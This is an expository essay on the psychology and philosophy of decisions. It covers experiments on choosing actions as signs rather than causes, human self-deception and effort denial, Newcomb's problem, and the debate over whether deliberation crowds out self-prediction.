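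In one condition, plants bloomed 75% of the time with Fertilizer 1 and never without it, whether or not Fertilizer 2 was used. Of the 48 students, 45 chose Fertilizer 1. The other condition was harder because both fertilizers helped. Plants bloomed 60% of the time with Fertilizer 1 alone, 20% with Fertilizer 2 alone, 80% with both and 0% with neither. Here 39 of the 48 chose Fertilizer 1, the stronger cause.

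The students were much worse at describing what they had learned. On a scale from −100 (always prevents blooming) to +100 (always produces it), their average ratings were −23 for the useless fertilizer and −10 for the weaker of the two working fertilizers, as if both did harm. Still, 47 of the 48 in the first condition and 43 in the second chose the fertilizer they had rated higher.

These results show that people can use experience to make sensible choices, but not that they treat a choice as an intervention. Neither condition had a common cause, and the two fertilizers were uncorrelated, so a student could get the right answer every time by picking the fertilizer associated with more blooms, without thinking about causation. To test whether people treat a choice as a cause or as a sign, the cases would need a common cause, such as good soil that both made plants bloom and led gardeners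 to use a particular fertilizer.

In a second experiment by Nichols and Danks, fertilizer raised the level of nitrogen, and nitrogen made the plant bloom. The students could apply either one. Nitrogen worked more often, but it paid $1 and fertilizer paid $3. For the 32 students who learned from cases, nitrogen had an 80% chance of success and an expected value of $0.80, while fertilizer had a chance of about 67% and an expected value of $2. Even so, 15 of them chose nitrogen.

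Their ratings suggest why. The average rating for fertilizer was 23, when the correct figure was about 66, and the most common single answer was 0. Nichols and Danks infer that many students were instead rating how much difference fertilizer makes once the nitrogen is already there, for which 0 is correct. If so, they were holding the nitrogen fixed even though the fertilizer would have changed it. This mistake is the opposite of backtracking, which changes too much of the situation. Another 16 students read a description of the chain with the exact probabilities, and many of them also got the ratings wrong, so the difficulty isn't only in learning the probabilities from cases.

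### Cheating on a diagnosis

The best-known evidence on the other side predates all these studies. In *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, Quattrone and Tversky (1984) set out to show that people choose actions that are signs of a good outcome even when the actions do not cause it. In their first experiment, 38 students put a forearm into circulating cold water, exercised, and then repeated the cold-water test.

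*Self-deception as self-signalling* (Mijović-Prelec and Prelec, 2010) describes an experiment at a medical facility in which each student kept a hand in cold water until the pain became too much. The experimenters then told the students that people are born with one of two types of heart, that the worse type means a shorter and less healthy life, and that exercise affects the two types' tolerance of cold differently. They showed charts of life expectancy to support this. Some students heard that a bad heart would make them more tolerant of cold after exercise, and the others heard that it would make them less tolerant. After a minute on an exercise bicycle, the students put their hands back in the water.

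Most students' tolerance changed in the direction they had been told meant a healthy heart. Those told that tolerance was a good sign tended to hold out longer, and those told that it was a bad sign tended to give up sooner. Using both versions of the story was a good precaution, because exercise or practice might have changed everyone's tolerance, but neither could have moved the two groups in opposite directions.

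Keeping a hand in cold water didn't change anyone's heart, and the students had no reason to think it would. Like the cold bather, they seem to have done it because it would be a good sign. They were also spoiling the test, since a student with a bad heart could have gone home reassured if the story had been true.

In the debriefing, a significant minority admitted they had tried to influence the result. According to Mijović-Prelec and Prelec, these students were pessimistic about their hearts. The others had apparently changed their behaviour without believing they had done so, or at least without saying so. This suggests that good news reassures people only if they don't know they produced it themselves.

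With 38 participants, the experiment is too small to show how common such behaviour is, but later work supports the general pattern. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec list studies in which people adjusted their answers to personality questionnaires, ways of solving problems and pledges to charity to get a favourable picture of themselves. They also describe a study by Ravi Dhar and Klaus Wertenbroch in which shoppers were willing to pay relatively more for a wholesome option when there was a tempting alternative. Choosing an apple is a sign of self-control when cookies are also available, but not when the other foods are equally wholesome.

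That last result has other possible explanations. A shopper who picks the apple over the cookies may be paying for what she thinks is the better decision rather than for evidence about her character. The cold-water experiment is harder to explain in other ways, because one direction was better than the other only in what it was supposed to reveal.

### The voter who hopes to be typical

In their second experiment, Quattrone and Tversky gave each of 315 students one of two theories about what decides an election and asked whether they would vote. Wikisum's *Quattrone and Tversky*, a set of notes by graduate students, describes an election with two parties of 4 million supporters each and 4 million independents. In one theory, the two parties' supporters turn out at equal rates, so the independents decide the result. In the other, the independents split evenly, and the party that gets more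 of its supporters to the polls wins.

A single vote has the same causal effect under both theories, since it adds one to the party's total. But under the second theory it is also a sign, because a Party A supporter's decision to vote is some evidence that people who think like her will vote too, in which case her party will probably win. Under the first theory, her decision gives her no useful evidence about the result, because the other party's supporters will turn out in the same numbers as her own party's. More students said they would vote after reading the second theory.

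Quattrone and Tversky call this the voter's illusion, but it isn't entirely clear what the illusion is. They describe the second theory as letting voters imagine that they could *induce* like-minded people to vote, and inducing is causing. A student who believes that her decision somehow spreads to other supporters has a bad causal model, but she is treating her choice as a cause, as Hagmayer and Sloman would predict. If she has no such belief and votes because she would like to discover that her side is turning out, she is treating her choice as a sign. Either student would give the same answer to "would you vote?", so the answer can't distinguish them.

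A more ordinary explanation is that the students took the second theory, in which turnout on their side matters, as a request to vote. The election was imaginary, so agreeing took no effort. Keeping an arm in cold water hurts, so the first experiment is much better evidence that people will endure something unpleasant for a favourable sign.

### One part acts and another part interprets

Mijović-Prelec and Prelec try to explain how a person can arrange good news for herself and then believe it. They begin with a scene one of them witnessed. A doctoral student with nothing to show for about six years of work told friends that she would finish her dissertation within the year. One friend laughed and told her she never would, and she threw a glass of sherry in his face. The remark would have been merely wrong if she had been sure she would finish, but if she had been sure she wouldn't, it isn't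 obvious why she made the announcement.

Their explanation, *self-signalling*, divides the person into two processes. One selects actions, including statements, and the other observes the actions and infers what the person is like, much as an outsider would. The division matters only for traits that she cares about and cannot inspect directly, such as the state of her heart or how good her prospects really are. Let θ stand for the trait and θ° for its actual value. The value of an action x is then

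V(x, θ°) = u(x, θ°) + λ Σ v(θ) p(θ | x)

The first term, u(x, θ°), is how much she would like or dislike the outcome itself, given her actual trait. The second term is the value of the news. In it, p(θ | x) is the probability she gives to each possible value of the trait after seeing herself do x, v(θ) is how pleasant or painful it would be to discover that value, and λ is how much weight she gives these feelings when she chooses. If λ is zero, the news does not affect her choice.

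Even a small weight λ on what a choice reveals can change the choice. Suppose, as an invented example, that holding out for longer in the cold water causes her 5 units of pain, and that learning she has a healthy heart would bring her 100 units of relief. If holding out makes her 80% confident of a healthy heart and giving up makes her 20% confident, the news from holding out is worth 60 units more. With λ at only 0.1, that difference counts for 6 units, which is more than the 5 units of pain, so she keeps her hand in the water.

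The second term looks like evidential decision theory, which also uses the probability of a state given the act, but Mijović-Prelec and Prelec warn against confusing the two. The evidential formula omits θ°, the truth about a person that she cannot inspect. In their model, that truth still affects what she does, through the first term. Someone who finds cold water agonizing will give up sooner than someone who barely feels it, however much both would like good news. So the cold-water students need not have been following evidential decision theory, even in part. They may have valued how an action would make them feel about themselves, a feeling that the action causes.

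A person can interpret her own choice in a naive or a sophisticated way. On the *face-value* reading, she assumes that she acted only for the outcome and concludes, "I held out longer, so the cold must bother me less." Her choice then always reassures her. On the *rational* reading, she allows for her wish to hear good news and discounts the evidence, as we discount a stranger's good deed when we suspect that he wants to impress us.

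Discounting doesn't remove the motive. "I will finish on schedule" may reassure nobody, including the student herself, but people would believe her if she said "I won't finish on schedule." She therefore has to keep saying the first to avoid saying the second. The friend's remark may have hurt so much because he said what she was taking care not to say.

### An experiment with unfamiliar characters

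Mijović-Prelec and Prelec tested the model in a situation where a flattering interpretation costs money. They showed 85 Princeton students 100 Korean characters, which none of them could read, and asked whether each looked more "male" or more "female". An answer counted as correct, and earned two cents, if it matched the majority opinion of an earlier group.

In the second phase, the students saw the same characters in a new order. Before each one appeared, they had to guess whether it would be male or female, and after seeing it they classified it again. They earned two cents for each correct guess or classification, but got no feedback until the end. The guess was pure luck. Suppose a student had guessed "male" and then saw a character that looked female to her. She could admit that she had guessed wrong, or decide that the character looked rather male after all. Deciding that it looked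 male would only make her guess seem correct, and would probably cost her the two cents for classifying.

Some students could also win a $40 bonus if they were among the three best guessers, and others could win it if they were among the three best classifiers. The first group had more reason to want to believe that their guesses were right. In the model, a student who has guessed "male" says "male" again when

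c(2q − 1) + λaG > 0

Here q is the probability that she gives, deep down, to the character being male. The reward for a correct classification is c, and the reward for a correct guess is a. G is how much more likely a correct guess seems to her after she answers "male" than after she answers "female". If λ is zero, she says "male" only when q is above one half. If λ is 0.4, G is 0.5 and the rewards are equal, she says "male" whenever q is above 0.4. If a correct guess is instead worth four times as much as a correct classification, that threshold falls to 0.1.

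Mijović-Prelec and Prelec looked at trials in which a student changed her mind about a character. They compared changes that made her guess look right with changes that made it look wrong. The latter show how often people change their answers for no particular reason.

| | Bonus for classifying | Bonus for guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Changed her mind, and the guess now looked right | 18.3% | 23.4% |
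| Changed her mind, and the guess now looked wrong | 11.7% | 8.6% |
| Kept her first answer and admitted a wrong guess | 27.8% | 24.3% |
| Kept her first answer, which agreed with the guess | 42.2% | 43.8% |

The gap between the first two rows is 6.6 percentage points with a bonus for classifying and 14.8 with a bonus for guessing. Students with a bonus for guessing had less reason to classify well, but carelessness alone would not explain their larger gap. It should have led to more changes of both kinds, yet changes that made the guess look wrong were rarer in this group. A general dislike of contradicting oneself could account for some of the gap in both groups, but not for why it was larger with a bonus for guessing. Looking at students individually, Mijović-Prelec and Prelec found a statistically significant bias in 53% of those with a bonus for classifying and 73% of those with a bonus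 for guessing.

The most biased students were the best classifiers in the first phase, with 66.2% correct, but fell to 62.8% in the second, about the same as everyone else. Their bias also did little to raise their confidence. Students with a moderate bias became more confident after an answer that confirmed their guess. The estimated benefit was greatest for those who confirmed about 65% of their guesses and smaller for those who confirmed far more.

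This fits the two readings. A student who seems to be right slightly more often than chance may take that at face value, while one who seems to be right three times out of four by guessing should become suspicious. But Mijović-Prelec and Prelec inferred awareness from how often people confirmed their guesses and didn't measure it, so the idea that people who know about their bias get no comfort from it is plausible but unproven. The very biased students also confirmed their guesses quickly, which suggests that they weren't searching each character for signs that it was male.

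### "I chose this" and "it happened to me"

If the cold-water students had regarded holding out as an intervention, it should not have reassured them. In *Effort denial in self-deception*, Fernbach, Hagmayer and Sloman (2014) propose that people who deceive themselves are unsure whether they intervened. On this account, such people divide their belief between two possible causes of the action, their own free choice and something outside their conscious control, and then give more weight to whichever is better news.

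The account relies on a familiar feature of causal reasoning that Ambuehl and colleagues call explaining away. Once we know one plausible cause of an outcome, we put less weight on the others. If a student knows that she stayed in the water through effort, she doesn't need to assume she has a healthy heart to explain it.

The cold-bath figures can make this concrete. Suppose that half of all people have healthy hearts, that tolerance rises after exercise in 80% of them and in 20% of everyone else, and that anyone who makes an effort can hold out longer. A student notices that she has held out longer. If it happened by itself, the probability that her heart is healthy is 0.8. If she did it by effort, it is still 0.5. When she is 70% sure that it happened by itself, her overall estimate is

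0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.71

If she were only 30% sure, it would be 0.59. She can therefore improve the news by being less sure that she tried, without changing any of her beliefs about hearts.

Fernbach and colleagues call this *effort denial* and looked for it in two experiments. The first resembled the cold-water study, but concerned skin instead of hearts. Women were told that their pain tolerance was a sign of how good their skin would be in future. Their tolerance shifted in the direction that meant better skin, yet their judgements of their own effort implied the opposite. The second experiment found the same pattern in a search for hidden pictures, where performance was supposed to be a sign of self-control. These results are closer to direct evidence of the mechanism than the students' denials in 1984, because an experimenter can compare what people did with how hard they say they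 tried. Some of the women may still have known they were trying and preferred not to admit it to the experimenter.

Effort denial should be harder when the facts are clear. Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010), in *Self-deception requires vagueness*, tested this in four dot-tracking experiments. They told participants to go as fast as possible, and that going fast was a sign of either above-average or below-average intelligence. Some people then got vague feedback on their speed, and others got precise values. Only those with vague feedback deceived themselves. A person who hears that she was "fairly quick" can tell herself that this is simply how she is, which is harder to do when she has an exact time to compare with her last one.

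Studies of cheating on tests support the same conclusion. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *The Effect of Negative Feedback on Positive Beliefs in Self-Deception*, gave some people a test with hints to the answers printed below it, then asked everyone to predict their scores on a second test without hints. Those given hints predicted higher scores than the others but did no better. They had raised their marks by using the hints, then treated those marks as a sign of ability. In a later study, *The influence of different negative feedback on the decay of self-deception* (2025), the effect persisted over several tests when people got no feedback or ambiguous feedback, but disappeared after real negative feedback.

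Precision alone may not be enough, though. In the experiment with Korean characters, each student had to press a key to give a definite answer, so she could hardly deny having chosen it. But she could misjudge why she had chosen it, because nobody told her which answers were right. Vagueness about the reason for an act seems to have the same effect as vagueness about the effort behind it.

These findings partly reconcile the two bodies of evidence. In the experiments that support Hagmayer and Sloman's theory, people made a deliberate choice, often after reading a story that explained what caused what. People who acted to produce a favorable sign about themselves had usually been doing something that comes in degrees, such as bearing pain or moving quickly, and the result concerned a trait that mattered to them. In those conditions, people can easily alter an act slightly without noticing,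 which would be harder with a choice such as getting a dog.

This contrast comes from comparing studies that differ in many ways, so it is less secure than a result from a single experiment and doesn't show which condition matters most. A better test would keep the desirable trait the same and vary only whether people respond by degrees or make one deliberate choice. The size of the reward probably matters less. Ambuehl and colleagues report several economic experiments in which people's biases in judgement weakened only slightly, if at all, when the stakes rose by orders of magnitude.

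### Newcomb's problem doesn't need self-deception

Among the *Scientific American* readers who took a side on Newcomb's problem, about seven in ten preferred to take only the closed box. Unlike the cold-water students, these readers had nothing to hide from themselves, since the choice is a single deliberate act and they wrote letters to explain it. If they were treating their choice as a sign, they were doing so openly, so effort denial cannot explain why.

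People who took only the closed box may not have been treating their choice as a sign. They may have believed that the being really could see the future, so that their choice helped determine what it put in the box, which is strange but still causal reasoning. They may also have suspected a trick and thought it safest to do what the being seemed to want. The Prisoner's Dilemma has the same ambiguity. A player may cooperate because she thinks her choice influences the other player's, or because she expects the two of them to think alike.

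An experiment could separate these possibilities by telling some players that their choice directly influences the other player's and telling others only that the two choices tend to match. The probability of a match would be the same in both groups. More players should cooperate in the first group if people are sensitive to causal structure, whereas the groups should cooperate equally often if people care only about what their choice is a sign of. Counting how many people take one box or two in Newcomb's problem cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

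### Is choosing a sign always a mistake?

The cold-water students made a mistake if they wanted to know about their hearts. A chart that links tolerance to life expectancy is informative only if people stop when the pain becomes too much. Once they aim for the healthy result, people with bad hearts produce it too, and the test becomes less accurate for everyone. But the predictor in Newcomb's problem is supposed to be reliable even about people who know how it works, so aiming to be the kind of person who takes one box doesn't make the prediction less accurate. Whether that makes it rational to take one box is a question for decision theory.

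If the students wanted to feel better, they are harder to call mistaken. Holding out does bring relief, which may be worth a minute of discomfort. But someone who believes a flattering result may put off seeing a doctor, and the most biased of the Princeton students lost some accuracy without becoming noticeably more confident.

Mijović-Prelec and Prelec suggest one way it could be useful to read one's own acts as signs. A single day's work adds almost nothing to the chance of finishing a dissertation, and the degree is years away, so the work brings little immediate reward. A person who can take a good day as evidence that she is the sort who finishes gets a reward that day. On this view, the process that interprets her acts should have little access to her feelings and intentions, which are easy to corrupt, and should rely on what she does. Self-deception is then a side effect of a useful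 way to reward persistence. This account of what such a mind would be good for is plausible, but the experiment with Korean characters doesn't test it.

People also sometimes fail to treat their choices as signs when they should. Ambuehl and colleagues give the example of a firm that advertises heavily every December and credits the campaign with holiday sales that might have happened anyway. The managers chose December because it is a good month for sales, so the campaign is partly a sign of high demand. They can easily think of it as an intervention instead, because they chose to run it. To find out what effect the advertising has, they would have to account for the reasons behind their decision, or flip a coin each year to decide whether to advertise.

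## Can a person predict a choice while she is making it?

The figures that made the cold bath look attractive came from dividing by the probability that a person takes one. That probability is easy to estimate for a stranger. Someone who is still deciding would need an *option-credence*, the probability an agent gives, while deliberating, to taking one of her own options. Several philosophers deny that she has or needs such a probability. Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that decision theory should do without option-credences, and Isaac Levi later summarized the position in the slogan that deliberation crowds out prediction.

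Neither of them denies that other people can predict her choice. A waiter who has served her for years may be 90% sure that she will order red wine. They disagree about whether she can assign a probability to ordering red while she is still choosing between red and white.

### How strong is the claim?

*Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (Rabinowicz 2002) distinguishes two versions of the claim that it does. On the weak thesis, a person who is choosing gives none of her options a probability of 0 or 1. On the strong thesis, she gives them no probability at all. The weak thesis has had more supporters, probably because it is hard to see what someone has left to decide once she is certain what she will do.

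Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, thinks even the weak thesis needs correcting, because a probability of zero doesn't always mean that someone has ruled a thing out. If a fair coin is tossed forever, the probability that the share of heads fails to settle at one half is zero, but it could still happen. In Levi's version, a person who is choosing must regard each option as a serious possibility, meaning she isn't absolutely certain she won't take it.

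The strong thesis could mean that option-credences are impossible, that they are irrational, or that they are useless for making the choice. Levi complains that critics attack a stronger claim than his. Rabinowicz had described him and Spohn as arguing that option-credences lead to contradiction or incoherence. Levi replies that a person can have them and be coherent, but that they are "a useless epiphenomenon as far as deliberation is concerned". His complaint is only partly fair, because he also writes that we ought to disallow such probabilities. He seems to hold that they are useless in themselves and that they cause trouble for anyone who tries to use them as she uses her other probabilities.

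### Betting on your own act

Spohn and Levi both begin with an old way of measuring belief. To find out how likely someone thinks rain is, we offer her a ticket that pays $10 if it rains. If $3 is both the most she would pay for it and the least she would sell it for, her *betting rate* is 3/10, and we can take 0.3 as her probability of rain.

Now suppose the ticket costs $3 and pays $10 if she raises her hand. She buys it, raises her hand and gains $7. She would do the same if it cost $9. By the usual method, we would have to conclude that she had been at least 90% sure she would raise her hand, although she may not have thought of doing so until she saw the ticket.

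Spohn's diagnosis is that her willingness to bet on her own act depends on how much she stands to gain and has nothing to do with the odds. Rabinowicz illustrates this with an act that someone will perform only for a gain of more than $4. Perhaps the room is quiet and raising a hand is embarrassing. The most she will pay for a ticket is then about $4 less than it pays out:

| Ticket pays | Most she will pay (just under) | Probability this would imply |
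|---|---|---|
| $6 | $2 | 0.33 |
| $10 | $6 | 0.60 |
| $15 | $11 | 0.73 |

Small tickets on rain should all give roughly the same ratio, even if their sizes differ. For tickets on raising her hand, the ratio changes with every ticket, so she has no single betting rate for it.

A bet can even reverse a previously certain choice. For example, the woman with the two bills might take the $5 if someone sold her a $3 ticket that pays $10 for doing so.

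| | Buys the ticket | Refuses the ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the $5 | $5 + $10 − $3 = $12 | $5 |
| Takes the $10 | $10 − $3 = $7 | $10 |

She will buy the ticket and take the $5, although a minute earlier she was sure she would take the $10. Liu and Price (2019) analyse bets of this kind in the same way in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*. The ticket gives her four combinations to choose from, and she can compare them without estimating which bill she is likely to take.

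### Does the betting argument show anything about belief?

Rabinowicz first objects that buying a ticket on an act is not the same as deciding to perform it. If the person suspects that she will buy the ticket and then lose her nerve, the $3 matters because she may lose it. Spohn could exclude such doubts by assuming she is certain she will do what is rational. But if she also knows which act is rational, she is certain what she will do, and the weak thesis rules that out.

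Levi answers that he means a different case, in which someone who is deliberating can choose "buy the ticket and raise my hand" as a single option. If she can't count on her hand going up when she chooses that, then she isn't really deciding whether to raise it. Levi seems right about cases in which she makes both choices at once.

Rabinowicz has a better objection, which grants part of the betting argument. Offering her the ticket makes her more likely to raise her hand, so her response can't reveal how likely she was to raise it before. This makes the bet a bad way to measure her belief, but it doesn't show that she had no belief, just as a thermometer that heats the water doesn't show that the water had no temperature. Joyce (2002) argues in *Levi on causal decision theory* that Levi's arguments rely on a flawed model of how to measure belief. Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*,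 gives an example that doesn't involve deliberation. He is very confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars by falling asleep, he would lie awake pounding his pillow. Placing the bet would destroy his confidence, even though he was confident before.

Rabinowicz also describes a betting arrangement that would not disturb the probability it measures. The person agrees either to buy or to sell, for $3, a ticket that pays $10 if she raises her hand. The other party decides which, and she has no idea what they will choose. She would gain by raising her hand as a buyer and lose by raising it as a seller, so the agreement gives her no clear motive either way. If P is her probability of raising her hand, buying is worth 10P − 3 and selling is worth 3 − 10P. One of these is negative unless P is 0.3, so if she judges the agreement by its worst case, she will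 accept it only when the price matches her probability. Rabinowicz admits that people rarely know so little about what the other party wants. The arrangement is useful mainly as a reply to anyone who thinks that an option-credence could have no connection with betting.

### Does certainty leave anything to choose?

Levi uses bets in a second argument, about what he calls vacuity. Suppose the woman can buy a ticket that pays $10 if she takes the $10 bill. She prefers that bill anyway, so she can pay up to $10 for the ticket without ending up worse off. Her betting rate is therefore 1 for taking the ten and 0 for taking the five. If betting rates are beliefs, she is absolutely certain that she will take the ten. By the weak thesis, taking the five is then not one of her options.

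Levi thinks the same would happen in every choice. A person would have only rational options, and a principle such as "take the larger sum" would never rule anything out. He finds this unacceptable and concludes that people who are choosing should not have credences about which option they will take that work like their other probabilities.

Hájek sorts the arguments for the crowding-out thesis into four groups (agency, vacuity, betting and decision theory) and rejects them all. He answers the vacuity arguments by saying that a rational person need not be certain that she is rational, since her evidence about herself is never that good. Even if she were certain that she would choose rationally, she might not know yet which option was the rational one, and could deliberate to find out.

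Neither reply helps much when she is choosing between two bills, because she sees the rational choice at once. Hájek has another reply that does help, which is that someone who is certain she will choose the red wine is still *able* to choose the white. Levi counts an option as available only if it is compatible with what the chooser is certain of, whereas Hájek thinks "available" more naturally means that she could take it. In Hájek's sense, "take the larger sum" still rules out the $5, even if there was never any chance that she would take it. That seems enough to keep the principle from being empty. Levi's narrower sense also has some appeal, since diners at Hájek's imaginary restaurant are able to drink the petrol on the menu, but hardly anyone deliberates about doing so.

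### Would option-credences be any use?

Spohn has a simpler argument that doesn't involve bets. A person who is choosing takes the act she likes best, however likely she was to take it. Her option-credences make no difference to what she should do, so there is no point in including them in a theory of decision.

Joyce accepts the first part. In a passage that Liu and Price quote, he says it is always fallacious to reason "I am likely (unlikely) to A, so I should A." But he thinks an explanation of what *causes* an action has to include the person's beliefs about her own decisions, even though those beliefs don't help justify the action. To see an act as under her control, a person has to believe that deciding on it will bring it about, and Joyce argues that she can't reach a decision without forming beliefs about what she is deciding.

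Rabinowicz suggests that such predictions have a practical use, since someone with many options can save time by giving little thought to those that look unattractive and that she is unlikely to take anyway. This is risky, because the man who always takes the $5 would give little thought to the $10 for the same reason.

Option-credences seem to matter more when a person's leanings are evidence about the world. Suppose a man has to choose between Damascus and Aleppo, and believes that Death is waiting in whichever city a reliable prediction says he will visit. The more he leans towards Damascus, the more likely he thinks it is that Death is there, so Aleppo begins to look better, and leaning towards Aleppo has the opposite effect. Rabinowicz points out that changing option-credences would explain why he can't settle. Hájek cites the philosopher Brian Skyrms, who treats all deliberation in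 this way. In Skyrms's model, the agent starts with a probability for each option, uses those probabilities to evaluate the options, and raises the probability of those that look better than her present undecided state. She repeats this until the probabilities stop changing. A ban on option-credences would therefore rule out most of what this model counts as deliberation.

People could have option-credences even if these were useless for deciding. Hájek quotes Edward Elliott's comparison with preferences about events outside one's control. In standard theories, these preferences make no difference to which act someone should choose, but she can still have them.

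A ban on assigning probabilities to a choice one is making would also be hard to limit to that choice. Hájek imagines choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, knowing that his wife will be worried if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he has no probability for going to Iraq, he can't have one for her being worried either, since the two would have to be equal.

Levi accepts that his thesis has large consequences, and even argues that Newcomb's problem is not a proper decision problem. Suppose that we describe the predictor's reliability by how often people do what it predicted. The chooser thinks there is a 99% chance that she will take only the closed box if the being predicted that, and a 1% chance if it predicted that she would take both. To work out from this what each choice shows about the prediction, she also needs a probability for the prediction itself. If it is 60% likely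 that the being predicted "closed box only", then the probability that she takes only the closed box is

0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.598

This is an option-credence, which Levi says she should not have. But the problem can be described without a probability of her own choice, because the usual calculation starts from how often the being is right about people who make each choice. So Levi's objection counts more against one way of stating Newcomb's problem than against the problem itself.

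### Asking yourself what you will do

Many people find the crowding-out thesis attractive because they feel that predicting yourself is incompatible with being free. Under the heading of agency, Hájek first parodies this idea as saying vague things about free will and mentioning Kant, then considers more definite arguments.

Huw Price has argued that a person making a choice has no evidence, from her own point of view, about what she will choose. Hájek replies that she knows how she chose in the past, as others may, and can also notice a slight inclination that nobody else can detect. If anything, she is better placed than the waiter to say how likely she is to order red. Jennie Louise considers the argument that people who predict their own choices treat themselves as mere objects pushed about by causes. Hájek answers that the waiter can predict her choice without denying that she is a free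 agent, so it is unclear why she would deny it by predicting her own choice.

Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, accept that a person making a choice may know more about herself than anyone else does, but argue that she comes to know it in a different way. They borrow an idea from the philosopher Richard Moran. To say whether you believed yesterday that it would rain today, you search your memory for evidence about yourself. But if somebody asks whether you believe that it is raining now, you look out of the window. The question about your present belief is transparent, in the sense that you answer it by thinking about the weather.

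Liu and Price think that questions about what you are about to do are transparent in the same way. They imagine a guesthouse owner who asks a guest whether he will have toast with his breakfast, and also whether he *expects* to order toast. The guest answers the first question by thinking about toast and making up his mind. While he is still deciding, he can answer the second only by making the same decision, even though it appears to ask for a forecast.

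On this account, he can know what he will do, and he learns it by deciding. While he is deciding, he can't also predict his choice by studying himself as he would study another guest. His phone could predict it from the record of his past breakfasts, and it might be right. Liu and Price say this changes nothing, because the phone isn't responsible for the decision.

Liu and Price are also relaxed about the probability gaps that worry Hájek. Until lunch, their detective Marple is 75% confident that the butler did it. Then she finds new evidence and spends the afternoon thinking about it. Reporting her confidence as 75% that afternoon would be misleading, but she doesn't have a new figure yet either. Any thinker who takes time to change her mind will have gaps like this. Liu and Price don't object if someone insists that Marple still has the old figure stored away. They think much of the argument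 over option-credences is about whether to call such stored figures "credences".

The guesthouse example makes it plausible that self-prediction can't replace a decision, but it is less convincing as proof that the two exclude each other. A guest who is wavering can say "I'll probably have the toast", and he seems to be reporting more than his past record. Liu and Price would allow this if he is describing how far his decision has got, and would object only if he is relying on that record. But a person can surely notice, halfway through making up her mind, that she always orders the same thing. She may have to stop deliberating for a second to notice it, which would make the conflict between deciding and predicting real but brief.

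### Beliefs that make themselves true

If a person can know what she will do by deciding, she may seem allowed to believe whatever she likes about it. David Velleman argued in 1989 that, in a sense, she is, and he calls this *epistemic freedom*. While deliberating, she may believe any one of several incompatible things about her next act, because whichever she believes will turn out to be true.

Liu and Price describe Joyce's version of the idea. Suppose a woman is sure that believing "I will order the red" would lead her to order the red, and that believing "I will order the white" would lead her to order the white. Whatever her prior evidence, she can adopt either belief knowing that adopting it will give her good evidence for it. This is not wishful thinking, because her belief helps cause the order. Simply deciding to believe that she will win the lottery would be wishful thinking, since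 that belief has no effect on the draw.

In Joyce's account of deliberation, her confidence that she is deciding on the red rises as the red comes to seem better than the white, and she has made up her mind when she becomes certain. Joyce says that she can legitimately ignore evidence about what she is likely to do, such as the waiter's 90%, but only for acts that she is deciding about now and that depend on nothing but her decision. Liu and Price conclude that Joyce is much closer to Levi than he thinks. Both hold that such evidence should not settle her choice, and they differ mainly over whether an intention is a kind of belief.

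Being free to believe either thing doesn't settle which one she should believe. If the man who takes the $5 is certain that he will take it, he may well be justified, and he will turn out to be right. But he still has no reason to take it. To find one, he would have to compare what he would get from taking each bill, and he makes his mistake in that comparison.

### Resolving against the odds

In *Deliberation and prediction*, a reply to Hájek, Vavova argues that his examples hide a real puzzle because wine and toast are easy to order once you have decided on them. She takes a harder example from the philosopher Berislav Marušić. A woman is thinking of running a marathon, which would require months of training, and she has kept about 30% of her past exercise resolutions. If she believes that she will stick to the training, she is believing against her evidence. If she doesn't believe it,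 it is hard to see how she can sincerely resolve to do it. People who marry or give up smoking face the same difficulty, and Vavova adds that a woman considering a career in philosophy does too if she knows how many women leave the field.

Vavova compares this with a marathon that admits runners by lottery. The woman would certainly complete the training, but she has only a 30% chance of getting a place. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on her running in both cases. Vavova thinks the woman herself should see the two cases differently, because she controls whether she trains but not whether she wins a place. If she treats her perseverance like a lottery draw, she is mistaken about what she controls and may cause the failure she expects.

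However, Vavova doesn't want the smoker to ignore the 30%. A smoker who forgets how hard it is to quit may try to do it alone, in a stressful month, and fail. So Vavova proposes that deliberation *complicates* prediction, meaning that the odds still matter but play a different role for someone who is deciding.

Vavova is less sure what that role is. She suggests that a person might be more confident of success than the statistics indicate, because free agents are less bound by statistics about their decisions than by statistics about lotteries. This is hard to accept, since the woman's earlier resolutions were all up to her too, and she still broke 70% of them. Vavova's other suggestion is that the 30% is weaker evidence about a resolution than about a lottery, so the woman should hold her estimate less firmly. That seems more promising. The figure describes how she did with her earlier plans,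 and she can now make a better one, whereas she can do nothing to improve her chances in a draw. Part of the puzzle remains, because whether she can rely on her own conduct months from now is a separate question from whether she can predict what she is deciding today.

### Predictions that defeat themselves

Askell (2019), in *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, argues that if an agent is free to choose, nobody can *always* predict what she will do, even with full information about her and even if she leaves nothing to chance. This claim is weaker than the crowding-out thesis because it allows people to predict their own choices most of the time. It is also broader, because it applies to predictions that other people make.

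Askell imagines a machine that predicts people's next act with 99% accuracy, and a rebel named Bob who does something only if he hears that he is less than 50% likely to do it. The machine can predict Bob well as long as he doesn't see its forecasts. If the researchers show him the forecast, no figure can be a good one, because he refuses at 70% and goes ahead at 30%. Bob's rule is completely predictable, and the machine fails only because he responds to its forecast. Askell compares this with the halting problem, the proof that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop.

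Bob could also be his own predictor, if he is good at foreseeing his acts and likes to do the opposite. He is then the reverse of Velleman's deliberator, because any belief he forms about his next act makes itself false. He may escape this if, in the moment between deciding and acting, he can't help foreseeing correctly what he will do, since he then has no time to rebel. This doesn't trouble Askell much, because it is unsurprising that a forecast can fail when it affects what it predicts. The example is also an exception to Joyce's rule that nobody should choose an act because she is likely or unlikely to do it. If Bob enjoys being unpredictable, a forecast gives him a good reason to do something else.

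### The woman who is sure she will take the $10

Unlike the rebel, the woman with the two bills can steadily believe that she will take the $10, because the belief gives her no reason to do otherwise. She also seems to choose the $10. On Levi's view, she can't hold this belief and make the choice at the same time. If she is certain from the start, taking the $5 is not a serious possibility for her and she has nothing to deliberate about. On Hájek's view, she is still able to take the $5 and can compare the bills however certain she is.

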